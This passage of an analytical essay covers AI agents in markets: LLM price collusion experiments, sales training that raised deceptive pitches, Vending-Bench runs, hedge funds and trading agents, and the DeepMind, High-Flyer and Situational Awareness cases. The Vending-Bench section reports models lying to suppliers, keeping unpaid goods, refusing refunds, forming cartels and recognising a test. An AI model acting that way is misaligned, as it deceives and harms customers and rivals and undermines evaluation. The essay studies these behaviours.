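Language models avoid the first problem because they are already trained. Fish and colleagues let two copies of GPT-4 set prices for 300 rounds. Each copy saw past prices along with its own sales and profits, and wrote plans for its next turn. Its main instruction was to maximize long-run profit. The instructions did not mention collusion or reveal that the competitor was an AI, and the two copies could communicate only through their prices. They quickly settled on prices above the competitive level.

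The wording of the instructions strongly affected prices. One version repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability. Another pointed out that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. Both led to high prices, but the first led to considerably higher ones, with profits close to the monopoly level. A manager could easily write the first version without thinking of price fixing.

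Fish and colleagues also tested why the models avoided cutting prices. They replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war and reran the experiment from earlier points. The agent then set higher prices. This is good evidence that the aim of avoiding price wars can affect pricing, but that aim may not be the main reason for the high prices, since only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war. In the August 2026 version of the paper, the main result also holds for GPT-5.2, for sellers of unequal strength and for sellers that use different programs. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), models chose how much of several goods to sell and divided the market between themselves.

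In these experiments the agents benefited their owners at customers' expense. But the competitor gained too, so collusion makes sellers richer as a group without giving the owner of the best AI a lead over other owners. Real markets have newcomers, changing costs, large buyers who negotiate, and often more than two sellers, all of which make high prices harder to maintain. Studies of petrol stations and rented homes examine whether real pricing software also raises prices.

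### Trading programs that hold back

Something similar can happen in financial markets. Suppose a share costs $100, two speculators know that it is worth $103, and every 1,000 shares they buy raise the price by $1. For simplicity, they pay the final price for all their shares. If each buys 1,000, the price reaches $102 and each makes $1,000. If each buys only 750, the price stops at $101.50 and each makes $1,125. Either could make more by secretly buying 1,125 shares while the other stuck to 750, so something has to restrain them if they are both to keep buying less.

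Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) found in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* that Q-learning programs can learn this restraint without communicating. Yang (2025), in a discussion of the paper, describes its setting as an endlessly repeated version of a standard economic model of trading, in which informed traders place orders without knowing the price they will get.

The programs reached this outcome in two ways, according to Dou and colleagues. The first works like a price war. If the price moves further than it should, each program treats this as a sign that another has traded too much and starts trading aggressively itself. This works only when there is little random trading, because otherwise the programs couldn't distinguish cheating from noise. It also requires many investors who pay little attention to information about the share's value.

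The second way is a mistake in learning. A program tries a large trade, loses money because of random price movements, and gives large trades a low value in its table. It then stops making them, so the low value is never corrected, even though large trades are profitable on average. If all the programs make this mistake, they all trade cautiously and all earn more. In an earlier version of the paper, Dou and colleagues attribute the combined effect to "both artificial intelligence and stupidity". This effect can make prices less informative and shares harder to trade. In the example above, the price ends $1.50 below the true value instead of $1.

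Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to calling the programs' behavior "collusion", because the word normally means a secret agreement and the programs have no agreement or intent. That distinction matters in court, but the investors on the other side of the trades lose the same amount either way. A better reason for caution is that the Wharton result comes from simulations with a simple learning method. Real trading firms use other methods and can test large trades deliberately.

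If this happens in real markets, it would make a superhuman trader harder to identify, because speculators who held back in their trading would earn more alpha than competition normally allows without having become better at forecasting.

### Training a model to sell

Agents could also raise profits by misleading customers. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training a model to sell makes it less honest. They had two small open models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches for electronics based on real Amazon descriptions. Another model played 20 customers, who compared two pitches for each product and said which they preferred and why. One training method taught the models to imitate the winning pitches, and the other also taught them to predict the customers' comments. A stronger model then checked the pitches for misrepresentation.

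| Model and training | Comparisons won against the untrained model | Misleading pitches before training | Misleading pitches after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, winning pitches | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, pitches and comments | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Llama, winning pitches | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, pitches and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |

The paper's summary reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these two figures, both for Llama, come from different training methods. The 14% rise is from a low base and amounts to about three more misleading pitches per thousand. In one example, a trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention the material.

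Misleading pitches became more common in all four cases, even though El and Zou had told the models to be truthful. But the results don't show that dishonesty sold the products. Qwen's misleading pitches increased most, by more than half with the first method, but its sales hardly changed. Llama's sales to simulated customers did increase, and in a test with people, participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%).

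A seller who used the trained Llama would probably gain, partly at the expense of a few misled buyers. El and Zou's customers could not return a product, leave a bad review or complain to a regulator, all of which make lying less profitable in a real shop. But a company with millions of customers could train on actual sales for much longer, and it might not check for misrepresentation.

### A simulated year with a vending machine

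Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI behaves in business, gives each model more freedom. In *Vending-Bench 2*, the model receives $500 and a simulated vending machine to run for a year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, orders stock, sets prices and answers customers. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and some go bankrupt. Andon Labs tells the model that only its bank balance at the end of the year counts. In another version, the Arena, several models run machines at the same location. Backlund and Petersson (2025) designed the original test, *Vending-Bench*, partly to measure how well an AI can acquire capital.

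Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives results from September and describes how the models behaved:

| Model | Average final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six Arena games |
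| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected collusion about 30 times |

Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. For example, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda when it told a new supplier that it paid $1.00. The supplier matched the false price, so the lie benefited the model's owner.

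However, misconduct does not explain which models earned the most. GPT-6 Astra earned the most and did not lie, so an owner who wanted the highest profit would have done best with an honest model. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes Arena games in which Opus 5 paid customers only $8.54 in refunds over six runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. Among Claude models, better behaviour has sometimes come with lower profits. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 joined fewer cartels than its predecessors and deceived no one, but also made less money.

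The cartels were often unstable. In one game that TechCrunch described (quoted in Reece, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its competitors to charge at least $2.15 for drinks that cost them all $1.50. When they agreed, it charged $2.14. Customers benefit from this undercutting, but only by a cent if nobody cuts further. Other plans looked more like attempts to gain control. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes a game in which Claude Fable 5 planned to make a competitor depend on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices.

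The simulation leaves out much of what keeps real businesses honest. Opus 5 decided to ignore refund emails partly because it saw no clear penalty, but a real shop would face one. The instructions reward only profit, whereas a real company might also tell its agent to obey the law. AI companies also give their models general rules about whom to serve.

Models may also realize that the business is simulated. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report from 新智元, describes a run in which Claude Fable 5.2 recognized the test and recalled the paper about it. The model suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that customers' complaints were exam questions. It placed orders too small to get wholesale prices and ranked 12th. A model that knows the business is simulated might lie more freely than it would to a real supplier, or behave better because it expects someone to check.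 The test could therefore overstate or understate how honest the model would be in a real business.

The simulated profits are still modest. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a good strategy would make about $63,000 in a year, roughly four times Astra's result. In *AutoVend* (2026), a simulation with a network of machines and paid restocking visits, four of the five AI agents did worse than a program with fixed stocking rules.

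### Businesses with real money

Agents have done worse with real customers. On 30 November 2026 Andon Labs gave three of the newest models five businesses each to run for 77 hours, with bank accounts, websites and $1,000 per business. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* shows that all 15 businesses lost money. Faisal's *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (2026) reports that they took in $826 from 12 sales and lost $2,742 in total, before the cost of running the models.

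GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing but came first because it spent little, losing $89 on average. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales, mostly of permit reports for builders and same-day funeral programmes, but lost $203 per business because it spent heavily on advertising. Gemini 4 Neon lost $256 per business. It promised customers things it did not have and invented birth dates for sign-up forms, whereas Fable refused to enter a false one.

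Three days is very little time to start a business, and the rules banned unsolicited sales messages, so these losses are weak evidence of what an agent could earn in an established company. But they make it less likely that an owner could already turn a public model and some money into a fortune without human help.

In earlier trials, customers took advantage of the agents. Anthropic had a version of Claude run a small shop in its office in 2025, and the staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) found that none of its agents running real vending machines had made a meaningful profit, partly because they often put pleasing customers ahead of making money. The more recent simulations suggest newer models are much less generous, at least when their instructions mention only profit.

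### When both sides have agents

If everyone has a good agent, the advantages might cancel out. In Anthropic's estimates, a seller who switches from Haiku to Opus gets $2.68 more and a buyer who switches pays $2.45 less, so if both switch, the price rises by only 23 cents. Each would still have to pay for the better model to keep up with the other, so some of the money would go to the company that owns the model, whichever side bargained better.

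Agents could also help people who bargain badly, since they gain more from a competent agent than a professional negotiator does. In Project Deal, shy and aggressive users with the same model got similar prices, which suggests that personal toughness may matter less when agents negotiate. But people benefit only if they can get a good enough agent. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) lists two proposed remedies: basic agents for everyone, and credentials that would let an agent deal only with others of similar ability. The second would be hard to apply where people have little choice. For example, a tenant who needs a flat can't easily turn down every landlord with a better agent.

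The same paper argues that agents could reduce the older inequality between online platforms and their users. An agent that compares many shops and ignores advertisements would make it harder for a platform to steer users towards expensive products. But such agents would help much less against sellers that collude. Suppose they made customers far more sensitive to price, so that 0.25 became 0.1 in the formula for the two sellers above. The competitive price would fall from $1.47 to $1.20, but the monopoly price would fall only from $1.92 to $1.87. A seller would gain more by undercutting its rival but also lose more in the price war that followed, so collusion would be about as easy to sustain as before.

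## Market data on funds and traders that use AI

Hedge funds, which invest for rich people and institutions, rarely disclose how they use AI, so researchers have to infer it from the funds' trades. Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Asset Management*, did this for 644 hedge fund companies between 2016 and 2024, using the quarterly lists they publish of their US shares.

### Hedge funds that traded like ChatGPT

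They had ChatGPT read transcripts of earnings calls, in which a company's executives discuss its results with investors. For each company it answered 14 questions, such as whether revenue or employment would grow in the next quarter, with a score between −1 and 1. The researchers then checked how much these scores helped to explain a fund's trades, beyond five ordinary facts such as a company's size and recent share return:

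reliance on AI = variation in trades explained with the scores − variation explained without them

If the ordinary facts explain 20% of the variation and adding the scores raises this to 45%, the fund's reliance is 0.25, close to the average. About 21% of the companies were using generative AI by the end of 2022, over 40% in 2023 and nearly 60% in 2024, according to a test that allows for chance matches. In a survey of 33 of the funds, managers gave adoption dates similar to those from the test.

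Reliance on AI predicted funds' returns only after mid-2022, when a much better version of the underlying model had just become available. From then on, a fund at the 75th percentile of reliance earned 0.45 to 0.87 percentage points more alpha per quarter than one at the 25th percentile. This is about 2 to 4 percentage points a year, or $20 million to $40 million on a $1 billion portfolio.

The gains went mostly to large, old and active hedge funds, which already had an advantage. Small, young and less active ones showed no significant gain. Hedge funds that had advertised AI jobs before ChatGPT came out gained the most. For them, a typical (one standard deviation) increase in reliance on AI went with 1.32 percentage points more return per quarter, compared with 0.25 points for other hedge funds. Managers without hedge funds, such as mutual fund companies, got no clear benefit from the same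 tool, and their returns before adjusting for risk fell as reliance rose.

### What else could explain the gain

Sheng and colleagues calculated these returns as what each published list of shares would have earned over the following quarter. The calculation leaves out fees, bonds, short sales and quick trades, so these are not the returns that the funds' investors received.

Chance can also inflate the measure of reliance. Adding 14 variables to a calculation improves the fit even if they are random numbers, and the improvement is largest for funds with few holdings. Random scores would produce a reliance of about 0.26 for a fund with 54 holdings, which is the average in the study, and about 0.03 for a fund with 500. High reliance may therefore partly reflect having few holdings, and the main tests do not adjust for this. A separate test of early adopters, which required a closer match than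 chance would produce, gave similar results, which weakens this explanation but doesn't rule it out.

The period is also a problem because it covers only nine quarters, during which a few technology companies led the market. A fund that hired AI specialists early may also have bought AI shares early, and standard risk adjustments would not remove the effect of that bet on its returns.

The researchers tested whether ChatGPT caused the gains by checking whether the gains shrank in quarters when ChatGPT often broke down. They shrank on two measures of return, but not clearly on the two that adjust for more kinds of risk. About 80% of the surveyed funds said that outages made no noticeable difference to their work. The study is good evidence that funds trading in line with ChatGPT's scores did better for two years, but much weaker evidence that using ChatGPT caused this.

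There are also signs that the advantage did not last. In 2022, the gap between buying and selling prices was wider for shares that high-reliance funds traded heavily, which would be expected if market makers feared better-informed customers. By 2024, when most hedge funds had the tool, the gap was no longer wider for those shares.

### Fund managers whose trades are predictable

Mutual fund managers face a different threat from AI, because much of what they do follows a pattern. Cohen, Lu and Nguyen (2026), in *Mimicking Finance*, trained a small neural network, of a type invented in 1997, on five years of a fund's holdings, along with data about the companies and the economy. It then predicted, for the next two years, whether the manager would buy more of each stock, sell some or keep about the same amount. Across 1,706 American funds from 1990 to 2023, it was right 71% of the time. Always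 guessing the manager's most common action was right 52% of the time.

Managers who had been in the job for a long time or ran several funds were easier to predict, while those with more of their own money in the fund were harder to predict. The least predictable fifth beat similar funds by 0.36% over the following year, and the most predictable fifth trailed by 0.42%. Within portfolios, too, holdings for which the network's prediction was wrong returned more, at 7.98% a year compared with 7.07% for those it predicted correctly.

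A theoretical model by Cohen and colleagues implies that skilled managers would earn more and ordinary ones less once a program can predict routine trades. At present investors see how much a manager trades but can't tell routine trades from insightful ones, so a mediocre manager can look busy. With the program's predictions, investors could subtract the routine trades and pay only for the rest.

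They have no pay data to test this, and pay may adjust slowly. Investors have been able to buy cheap index funds for decades, and many still pay managers who do worse. The network predicts only the direction of a trade, not its size, and it learned from a human manager's past decisions. Nobody knows how well it would run a fund for ten years after the manager left.

But if the copy is good enough, the fund company's owners can keep the savings on salaries until competitors force them to cut the fee. Suppose a fund holds $700 million, about the average in the study, and charges 0.7% a year, or $4.9 million. If a program replaces $2 million in salaries, that income would move from employees to the owners, even if the AI didn't beat the market.

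### Agents that traded for the public

Ordinary people can now have an AI trade for them too. The largest public record comes from DX Research Group, which ran two such services and published the results, most of them bad. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened.

In February and March 2026, users put real ether, a cryptocurrency, into 3,505 accounts called vaults. For 21 days, an agent running a Qwen model in each vault traded 12 memecoins, joke tokens with no business behind them. Users set sliders for preferences such as risk and trade size, and could add written instructions. The median vault ended with 49% of its starting value, and 16.2% of vaults made a profit. Users still withdrew 92% of the ether they had deposited, so either the larger vaults lost much less than the typical one or their owners took money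 out early.

Fees probably explain a large part of the losses. Each trade cost 2.3%, so buying a token and selling it at the same price lost about 4.5%. Fifteen such round trips with the whole account would halve it. The average vault made about 86 trades, though many trades used only part of the money. The agents also crowded into the same tokens. On 1 March, 1,544 of them bought one called FEET within an hour.

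The second service opened in June 2026 and let users' agents bet on prices with leverage, mostly in simulated accounts of $10,000 at live prices. By late July the agents had lost $217,000 in total, and they would have lost $148,000 even without fees. Over four days in August they made money on 41% of their completed trades, compared with 50% for a sample of ordinary traders on the same exchange. The sample came from the exchange's leaderboard, which may have made those traders look better than they were, but the simulation ignored some trading costs, which made the agents look better too.

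Many of the mistakes were simple. The agents typically used fivefold leverage in both calm and volatile markets. About 43% of their positions were up at least 3% at some point in the first day, but half of these still closed at a loss. Automatically selling after a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have improved the average result per trade by 0.39 percentage points, but the agents still wouldn't have made a profit.

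A better model might not have helped. Barton and colleagues replayed 416 recorded situations with three leading models and found no significant difference in the quality of their decisions. Claude Fable 5 cost $203.61 to run and one of the Qwen models cost $8.25. This suggests that members of the public can't buy an advantage just by choosing the most expensive subscription. However, the replay covered only one kind of short-term trading, and stronger models may still help with other kinds of investing.

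### The Chinese boom of 2025 and the losses of 2026

Professional funds that trade by computer had much better results, at least for a while. Chinese quantitative funds choose investments with statistical programs and, increasingly, with AI. In 2025, those that only bought shares and did not bet against any gained 44.7% on average, over 20 percentage points more than funds run by human stock pickers, according to Citic Securities figures in Hedgeweek's *AI-powered quant funds attract billions as Chinese investors shift from stock pickers*. The ten best-performing large firms were all quantitative, according to China Economic Review's *DeepSeek founder’s High-Flyer ranks among China’s top hedge-fund firms* (2026).

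A rising market explains part of this. The Shanghai Composite index gained 18.41% that year (GMT8 Press, *In 2025, over 80% of the private equity funds*, 2026), and the median Chinese private investment fund of any kind made 18.78% (Li, *China private investment funds achieved 25% return in 2025*, 2026). The index is also a poor benchmark for quantitative funds, because many of them prefer smaller companies.

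The same funds fell with the market in July 2026, losing about 17% on average as investors sold technology and AI shares, and then partly recovered, according to Hedgeweek's *China’s quant hedge funds rebound after July rout*. Asian funds run by human stock pickers did only slightly better, losing 15.2% that month, their worst on record, according to Goldman Sachs figures in another Hedgeweek (2026) report. Caixin's *全球六成对冲基金10月亏损 中国私募股票策略跌超一成* (2026) reports that Chinese quantitative funds that only bought shares lost 13.93% in October, compared with 11.35% for Chinese private stock funds in general.

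Chinese quant funds look better when compared with the indexes they try to beat. Hedgeweek's *China quant hedge funds suffer double-digit losses in October tech rout* (2026) gives figures for six types of fund, each with its own index. All six types trailed their indexes in October and were down for the year. But some were still ahead of their indexes for the year, and those measured against an index of very small companies led it by 18.5 percentage points. That is some evidence of skill, although shares in very small companies are expensive to trade and a strategy built on them can only handle a limited amount of money. None of these figures separates the effect of AI from that of the older statistical methods the funds also use.

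Computer-driven funds were having a good but unremarkable year. *AI selloff drives quant funds' worst performance since August* (Mackenzie and Cooper) reports that Goldman Sachs put their average gain at 10.8% by early July, down from 14.4% about two weeks earlier. Even if some AI was outperforming all of these funds, they were still making money on average.

### Records that leave out failures

Averages like these can mislead because failed funds drop out of them, a problem known as survivorship bias. Suppose 100 funds start the year, 80 gain 10%, and 20 lose 25% and close. The true average is a gain of 3%, but the surviving funds average 10%. In China, Reuters' *Quant funds in China hit hard by deep losses amid regulatory crackdown* (2024) reported an average loss of 8.6% in the first half of 2024, after which some firms left the business. The figures for 2025 describe funds that survived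 those losses, so they overstate what an investor choosing a fund in 2023 could have expected. Even the predictability study, which keeps funds that later closed, includes only those that lasted at least seven years.

Selective reporting adds to the problem. Hedge funds can usually choose whether to give their returns to commercial databases, and many start after a good year. Managers can also choose to publicize their returns when they look good. One Chinese fund, designed to make money whether or not the market rose, gained about 60% in the first five months of 2026 and then lost about 43% by 24 July, according to Hedgeweek (2026). If June was flat, someone who invested at the start of January had lost about 9% by 24 July, but the manager could have advertised the 60% gain at the end of May.

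The claims of EquiLibre, a Prague trading company, are hard to assess for the same reasons. Its founders built DeepStack, the first AI to beat professionals at no-limit Texas hold'em poker, and now train trading agents with similar methods. SiliconANGLE's *AI stock trading startup EquiLibre raises funding at a $500M+ valuation* (2026) reports that the company says it has not had a losing month since it launched the agents in 2025. EquiLibre has not published accounts that would let outsiders check this.

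Such a record would be impressive if it were complete. Even a fund with an excellent yearly Sharpe ratio of 2 has only about a 2% chance of going 12 months without a losing month, and a fund with a ratio of 4 has about a 20% chance. But it would not be evidence of a new kind of intelligence. In 2014, long before generative AI, the high-frequency trading firm Virtu told investors that it had lost money on only one of 1,238 trading days.

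A steady profit can also be small. SiliconANGLE reports that EquiLibre's agents trade billions of dollars a month, whereas Tech.eu's *Ex-DeepMind researchers land record Creandum funding to scale AI agents for Nasdaq* (2026) reports billions a day, through a partner firm. If the profit were 0.01% of the amount traded, trading $2 billion a month would earn $200,000 a month, and trading $2 billion a day would earn about $4.2 million a month. Creandum's *AI trading using reinforcement learning* also gives the daily figure. As EquiLibre's lead investor, Creandum presumably saw the accounts before it invested, which makes the figure somewhat more credible, but it now has a reason to promote the company.

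### Who gains when everyone has AI

J.P. Morgan Asset Management argues that AI coding tools and rented computers have lowered the barriers for new managers, according to Hedgeweek's *No, AI isn't lowering the barrier to entry for quant hedge funds*. Amadeo Alentorn, who runs $30 billion in computer-driven share funds at Jupiter Asset Management, disagrees. Jupiter has collected data for 20 years, including records of what its own trades cost, which a newcomer can't buy. Alentorn benefits if investors believe newcomers are at a disadvantage, but he is right that fixed costs such as data collection are a far heavier burden for a small fund.

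AI has cut the cost of building a trading strategy far more than the cost of finding one that works. Chris Taylor, a researcher at a London trading firm, told Hedgeweek that AI is good at carrying out experienced people's ideas but poor at coming up with its own, because its training data contain little good investment research and a great deal of bad research. New AI-built signals often perform very well on past data but add much less in live trading, even when researchers take precautions. A large firm can afford to test and discard many of these signals, while a beginner may put savings into the first one that looks good.

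When both sides have AI, large hedge funds with their own data and specialists probably gain most from trading, though competition among them seems to gradually reduce the advantage. EquiLibre plans to spend most of its new money on computing power, which suggests that newcomers will need a lot of capital too. The public is more likely to gain from lower fund fees than from owning a trading agent. Companies that run such agents can earn money whether or not their users make a profit. At 2.3% a trade, the roughly $20 million that the memecoin agents traded produced about $460,000 in fees.

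## Three cases: DeepMind's trading project, High-Flyer and Situational Awareness

People who build AI may also be able to trade with it, and three organizations have faced versions of that choice. Averages for hundreds of funds don't show what such people do. DeepMind, Google's AI lab, started a trading project and dropped it. High-Flyer, a Chinese trading firm, used some of its profits to create the AI company DeepSeek. Situational Awareness, a hedge fund run by a former OpenAI researcher, bet on companies that would profit from AI, and nearly collapsed.

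These three cases are a poor sample of AI builders. They became known because employees talked, regulators required filings, or the results were too dramatic to hide. A lab that traded successfully in secret, as Mollick expects, would not be among them. Even a random sample of three would be too small, because if one lab in ten had a secret trading desk, the sample would include none of those labs about 73% of the time. The cases are more useful for showing why each organization started or stopped trading, what it earned, and where the money went.

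### A trading project inside DeepMind

In December 2015, almost two years after Google bought DeepMind, a team from the asset manager BlackRock met DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, in London to discuss using AI to trade. They planned a project called DeepTick. DeepMind later decided to do the research alone, according to a November 2025 report by journalists who interviewed more than 30 current and former DeepMind employees and investors. More than 20 researchers and engineers worked on the research.

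One person told the journalists that the AI sometimes beat the market in simulations. This is weak evidence, because any strategy that differs from the market beats it some of the time, and simulations are often too optimistic. Former employees also said that markets proved difficult even for DeepMind's AI. The lab was then best known for AlphaGo, which learned the board game Go partly by playing against itself millions of times. A trading program can't learn this way from real markets, because they have only one history and other traders change their behaviour. One person said the project eventually "fizzled out".

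Accounts differ on how much Hassabis cared about the trading project. Three people said his focus was elsewhere, and staff were surprised that he did not make it a priority. At the BlackRock meeting he had compared DeepMind to the Apollo programme, with a mission to solve intelligence and then everything else. Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a book about Hassabis, suggests that he cared more. According to the headline of TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026), Hassabis secretly built a hedge fund inside DeepMind to beat Jim Simons, the founder of Renaissance. Mallaby also first got Hassabis's attention by talking about how Renaissance had applied AI to markets. The accounts could both be true if Hassabis wanted to beat Simons in 2016 but later became more interested in protein folding, which won him a Nobel Prize.

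Weak results probably played a large part in the end of DeepMind's trading project. Google would have had little reason to break up a team of 20 that was reliably making large profits, whatever Hassabis thought of finance. The case would suggest that a lab might choose not to use a superb trading system only if the AI could have earned billions and Hassabis preferred science.

DeepMind also had less need for trading profits than an independent lab. It spent more than $9.6 billion of Google's capital on operating expenses in the five years to 2024. Renaissance kept its most famous fund to about $10 billion, so even matching that fund would have earned several billion dollars a year, when Google's yearly revenue was passing $100 billion.

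### From trading profits to DeepSeek

Liang Wenfeng founded High-Flyer as a trading firm in 2015, used deep learning to choose trades, and built his own supercomputers. He started DeepSeek in 2023 with High-Flyer's resources. According to 虎嗅网's *到底是不是量化惹的祸？* (2026), he paid for DeepSeek's research out of trading profits instead of taking short-term outside money.

High-Flyer doesn't publish what it earns, but a rough estimate is possible. It manages over 70 billion yuan (about $10 billion), and its funds gained 56.55% on average in 2025, according to 虎嗅网's *梁文锋又要闷声融资500亿，旗下量化多只产品年内收益转负* (2026). If it charges 1% a year plus a fifth of any gains, which are common hedge fund terms, it would earn about 8.6 billion yuan ($1.3 billion) on 70 billion yuan in a year like 2025, and only 0.7 billion yuan in a year without gains. The 2025 figure is probably too high, since the firm likely managed less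 money at the start of that year.

Income on this scale is enough to start an AI lab, but not to fund one that competes with the largest American companies. In June 2026 DeepSeek raised about 51 billion yuan in its first outside funding round, almost six times the estimated income for a very good year. Liang put in about 20 billion yuan himself, the technology company Tencent about 10 billion and the battery maker CATL about 5 billion. By August DeepSeek was seeking another 50 billion.

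Liang's own money also helped him keep control. The other investors accepted a five-year lock-up and no voting rights, and *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) links his grip on the company to his decision to lead the round. Liang got his start in trading, but the round valued DeepSeek at 338 billion yuan or more, at least 39 times the estimated trading income for 2025.

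High-Flyer's returns don't suggest that it has a superhuman trader. Its average return in 2025 was about 12 percentage points above the average for Chinese quantitative funds that only bought shares, which is very good but not unheard of. *梁文锋旗下幻方量化，多只产品年内收益转负，9只产品7月跌幅超过20%* (李, 2026) reports that all nine of its listed funds fell by more than 20% in July 2026, leaving eight down for the year and the ninth up 0.04%. A fund that loses 21% in July and ends the month level for the year must have gained about 27% in the first half, so these funds had done well until then.

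The Chinese market caused most of the July loss. The CSI 1000, an index of smaller Chinese companies, fell by nearly 20% that month, according to 中财网's *DeepSeek创始人量化基金7月暴跌超20%* (2026). Several of High-Flyer's funds are built around a share index and try to beat it slightly, so they fall when it does. But they lost more than the 17% average for quantitative funds that only buy shares, and a secret advantage would have made them lose less.

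Reports on the two companies describe money and other resources moving from High-Flyer to DeepSeek, but none describes a DeepSeek model choosing High-Flyer's trades. High-Flyer's staff may well use DeepSeek's models to write code or read company reports, as other firms can. Liang could also trade his own money in an account outside the nine funds.

If Mollick is right about what an owner would want, Liang would have wanted to keep a strong model for trading. Few people were better placed to do so, because he already had the brokers, the data and the experienced traders. But DeepSeek released its best-known model, R1, for anyone to download. *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's surprising philosophy revealed in leak* (Feng, 2026) reports leaked remarks in which he put an ultimate goal in AI ahead of short-term gains. He may also have given up little if R1 was poor at predicting prices.

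### The returns and size of Situational Awareness

Leopold Aschenbrenner left OpenAI in 2024 and published a 165-page essay, *Situational Awareness*, which predicted very rapid progress in AI and a huge expansion of chips, data centres and power supply. That year he started a hedge fund of the same name, although he had never managed money professionally. *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the fund had grown to $1.5 billion by October 2025.

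The fund then gained 439% after fees in the first half of 2026 and lost 67% in July. 张, in *华尔街“AI股神”7月单月亏67%，清仓后致信道歉*, gives the returns up to May and July, and Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* gives the return up to September. The figures fit together:

| End of | Return since January | $1 million invested on 1 January | $1 million invested on 1 July |
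|---|---|---|---|
| May | about 270% | $3.7 million | – |
| June | 439% | $5.39 million | – |
| July | about 80% | $1.8 million | $0.33 million |
| September | 88.5% | $1.89 million | $0.35 million |

Headlines about a 65% loss and an 88.5% gain are both accurate, but they describe different investors. The September figure doesn't include October's fall in AI shares.

Reports of the fund's size are harder to reconcile, partly because they measure different things. *situational awareness lp* (2026) cites a regulatory form that lists $9.28 billion of gross assets, which does not subtract what the fund owes. The fund's 13F filing for the end of March 2026 shows $13.68 billion, but *Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* (2026) notes that this includes put options with a notional value of $8.46 billion. Notional value is the value of the shares the options cover, and the options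 themselves usually cost far less.

Estimates of the fund's size in July range from $24 billion, in Faber (2026), *Star AI investor Leopold Aschenbrenner is unwinding trades after steep losses*, to a peak of $45 billion, in Son (2026), *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund*. The higher estimates are probably more accurate. Aschenbrenner's November letter to investors put the fund at just under $40 billion at the end of June, according to 晓静 (2026), *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信*. *爆仓前最后一个月，“AI股神”加仓美光、闪迪*, by 张, puts the fund's holdings in two memory-chip makers at $11 billion, or about a quarter of its net assets, which implies a total of about $44 billion. The lower figures may have been out of date, because the fund gained about 46% in June alone.

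The letter also reports net assets of a little over $4 billion in early 2026. A gain of 439% would have turned $4 billion into about $22 billion, so investors had probably added a lot of new money by June. The last investors to join did far worse than one would expect from the 88.5% figure.

### A correct view, borrowed money or AI decisions

Aschenbrenner was right about a great deal. His fund bought shares in SK Hynix, a South Korean maker of memory chips, at about 180,000 won each, and the price later reached 2.92 million won, about 16 times as much. According to the letter, the price rose because AI systems need so much memory. The fund also invested in Anthropic early in 2025, and that investment had risen about 14.8-fold by the time Anthropic listed.

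However, many other investors made similar bets. South Korea's main share index, which depends heavily on chip makers, more than doubled in the year to 22 June. Some of the fund's gain was therefore the ordinary return on AI shares during a boom. To estimate the fund's alpha, an analyst would have to compare its return with that of a basket of AI hardware shares bought with the same amount of borrowing.

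Borrowing multiplied the fund's return on its shares. If a fund borrows once and then leaves its positions alone, its gain before interest and fees is its leverage times the percentage rise in the shares it holds. For the fund to gain 439%, those shares would have to rise by 439% without borrowing, by about 270% with leverage of 1.6, or by about 110% with leverage of 4. Leverage can help explain the size of the gain, but the fund also had to own shares that rose very fast.

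There is little evidence that AI made the fund's investment decisions. *AI-Driven Hedge Fund Spends $49,315 a Day On Claude* (Duprey, 2026) reports that the fund was spending $18 million a year on Claude in November to help pick stocks, down from $23 million at the end of October. These figures date from months after the fund's large gains, and using a model for research is different from letting it trade. Competitors can also buy Claude. Aschenbrenner had published the fund's central idea, that AI would need far more chips and electricity, before the fund existed.

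In his letter, he treats the Claude bill as a sign of what other customers will pay. He calculates that if 50,000 people each spent $20 million a year on Claude, the revenue would be $1 trillion. But the fund owns part of Anthropic, so he has a financial interest in that forecast.

### How much Kelly's rule allows a fund to borrow

John Kelly, a scientist at Bell Labs, worked out his rule for the fastest long-run growth in 1956. Aaron Brown (2026), in *Hedge fund's 439% return should have been the warning*, applied the rule to a concentrated AI portfolio. Brown, a former head of financial market research at the investment firm AQR, assumed very generously that the shares would beat cash by 40% a year on average, with a yearly volatility of 50%. For a portfolio like this, the rule is

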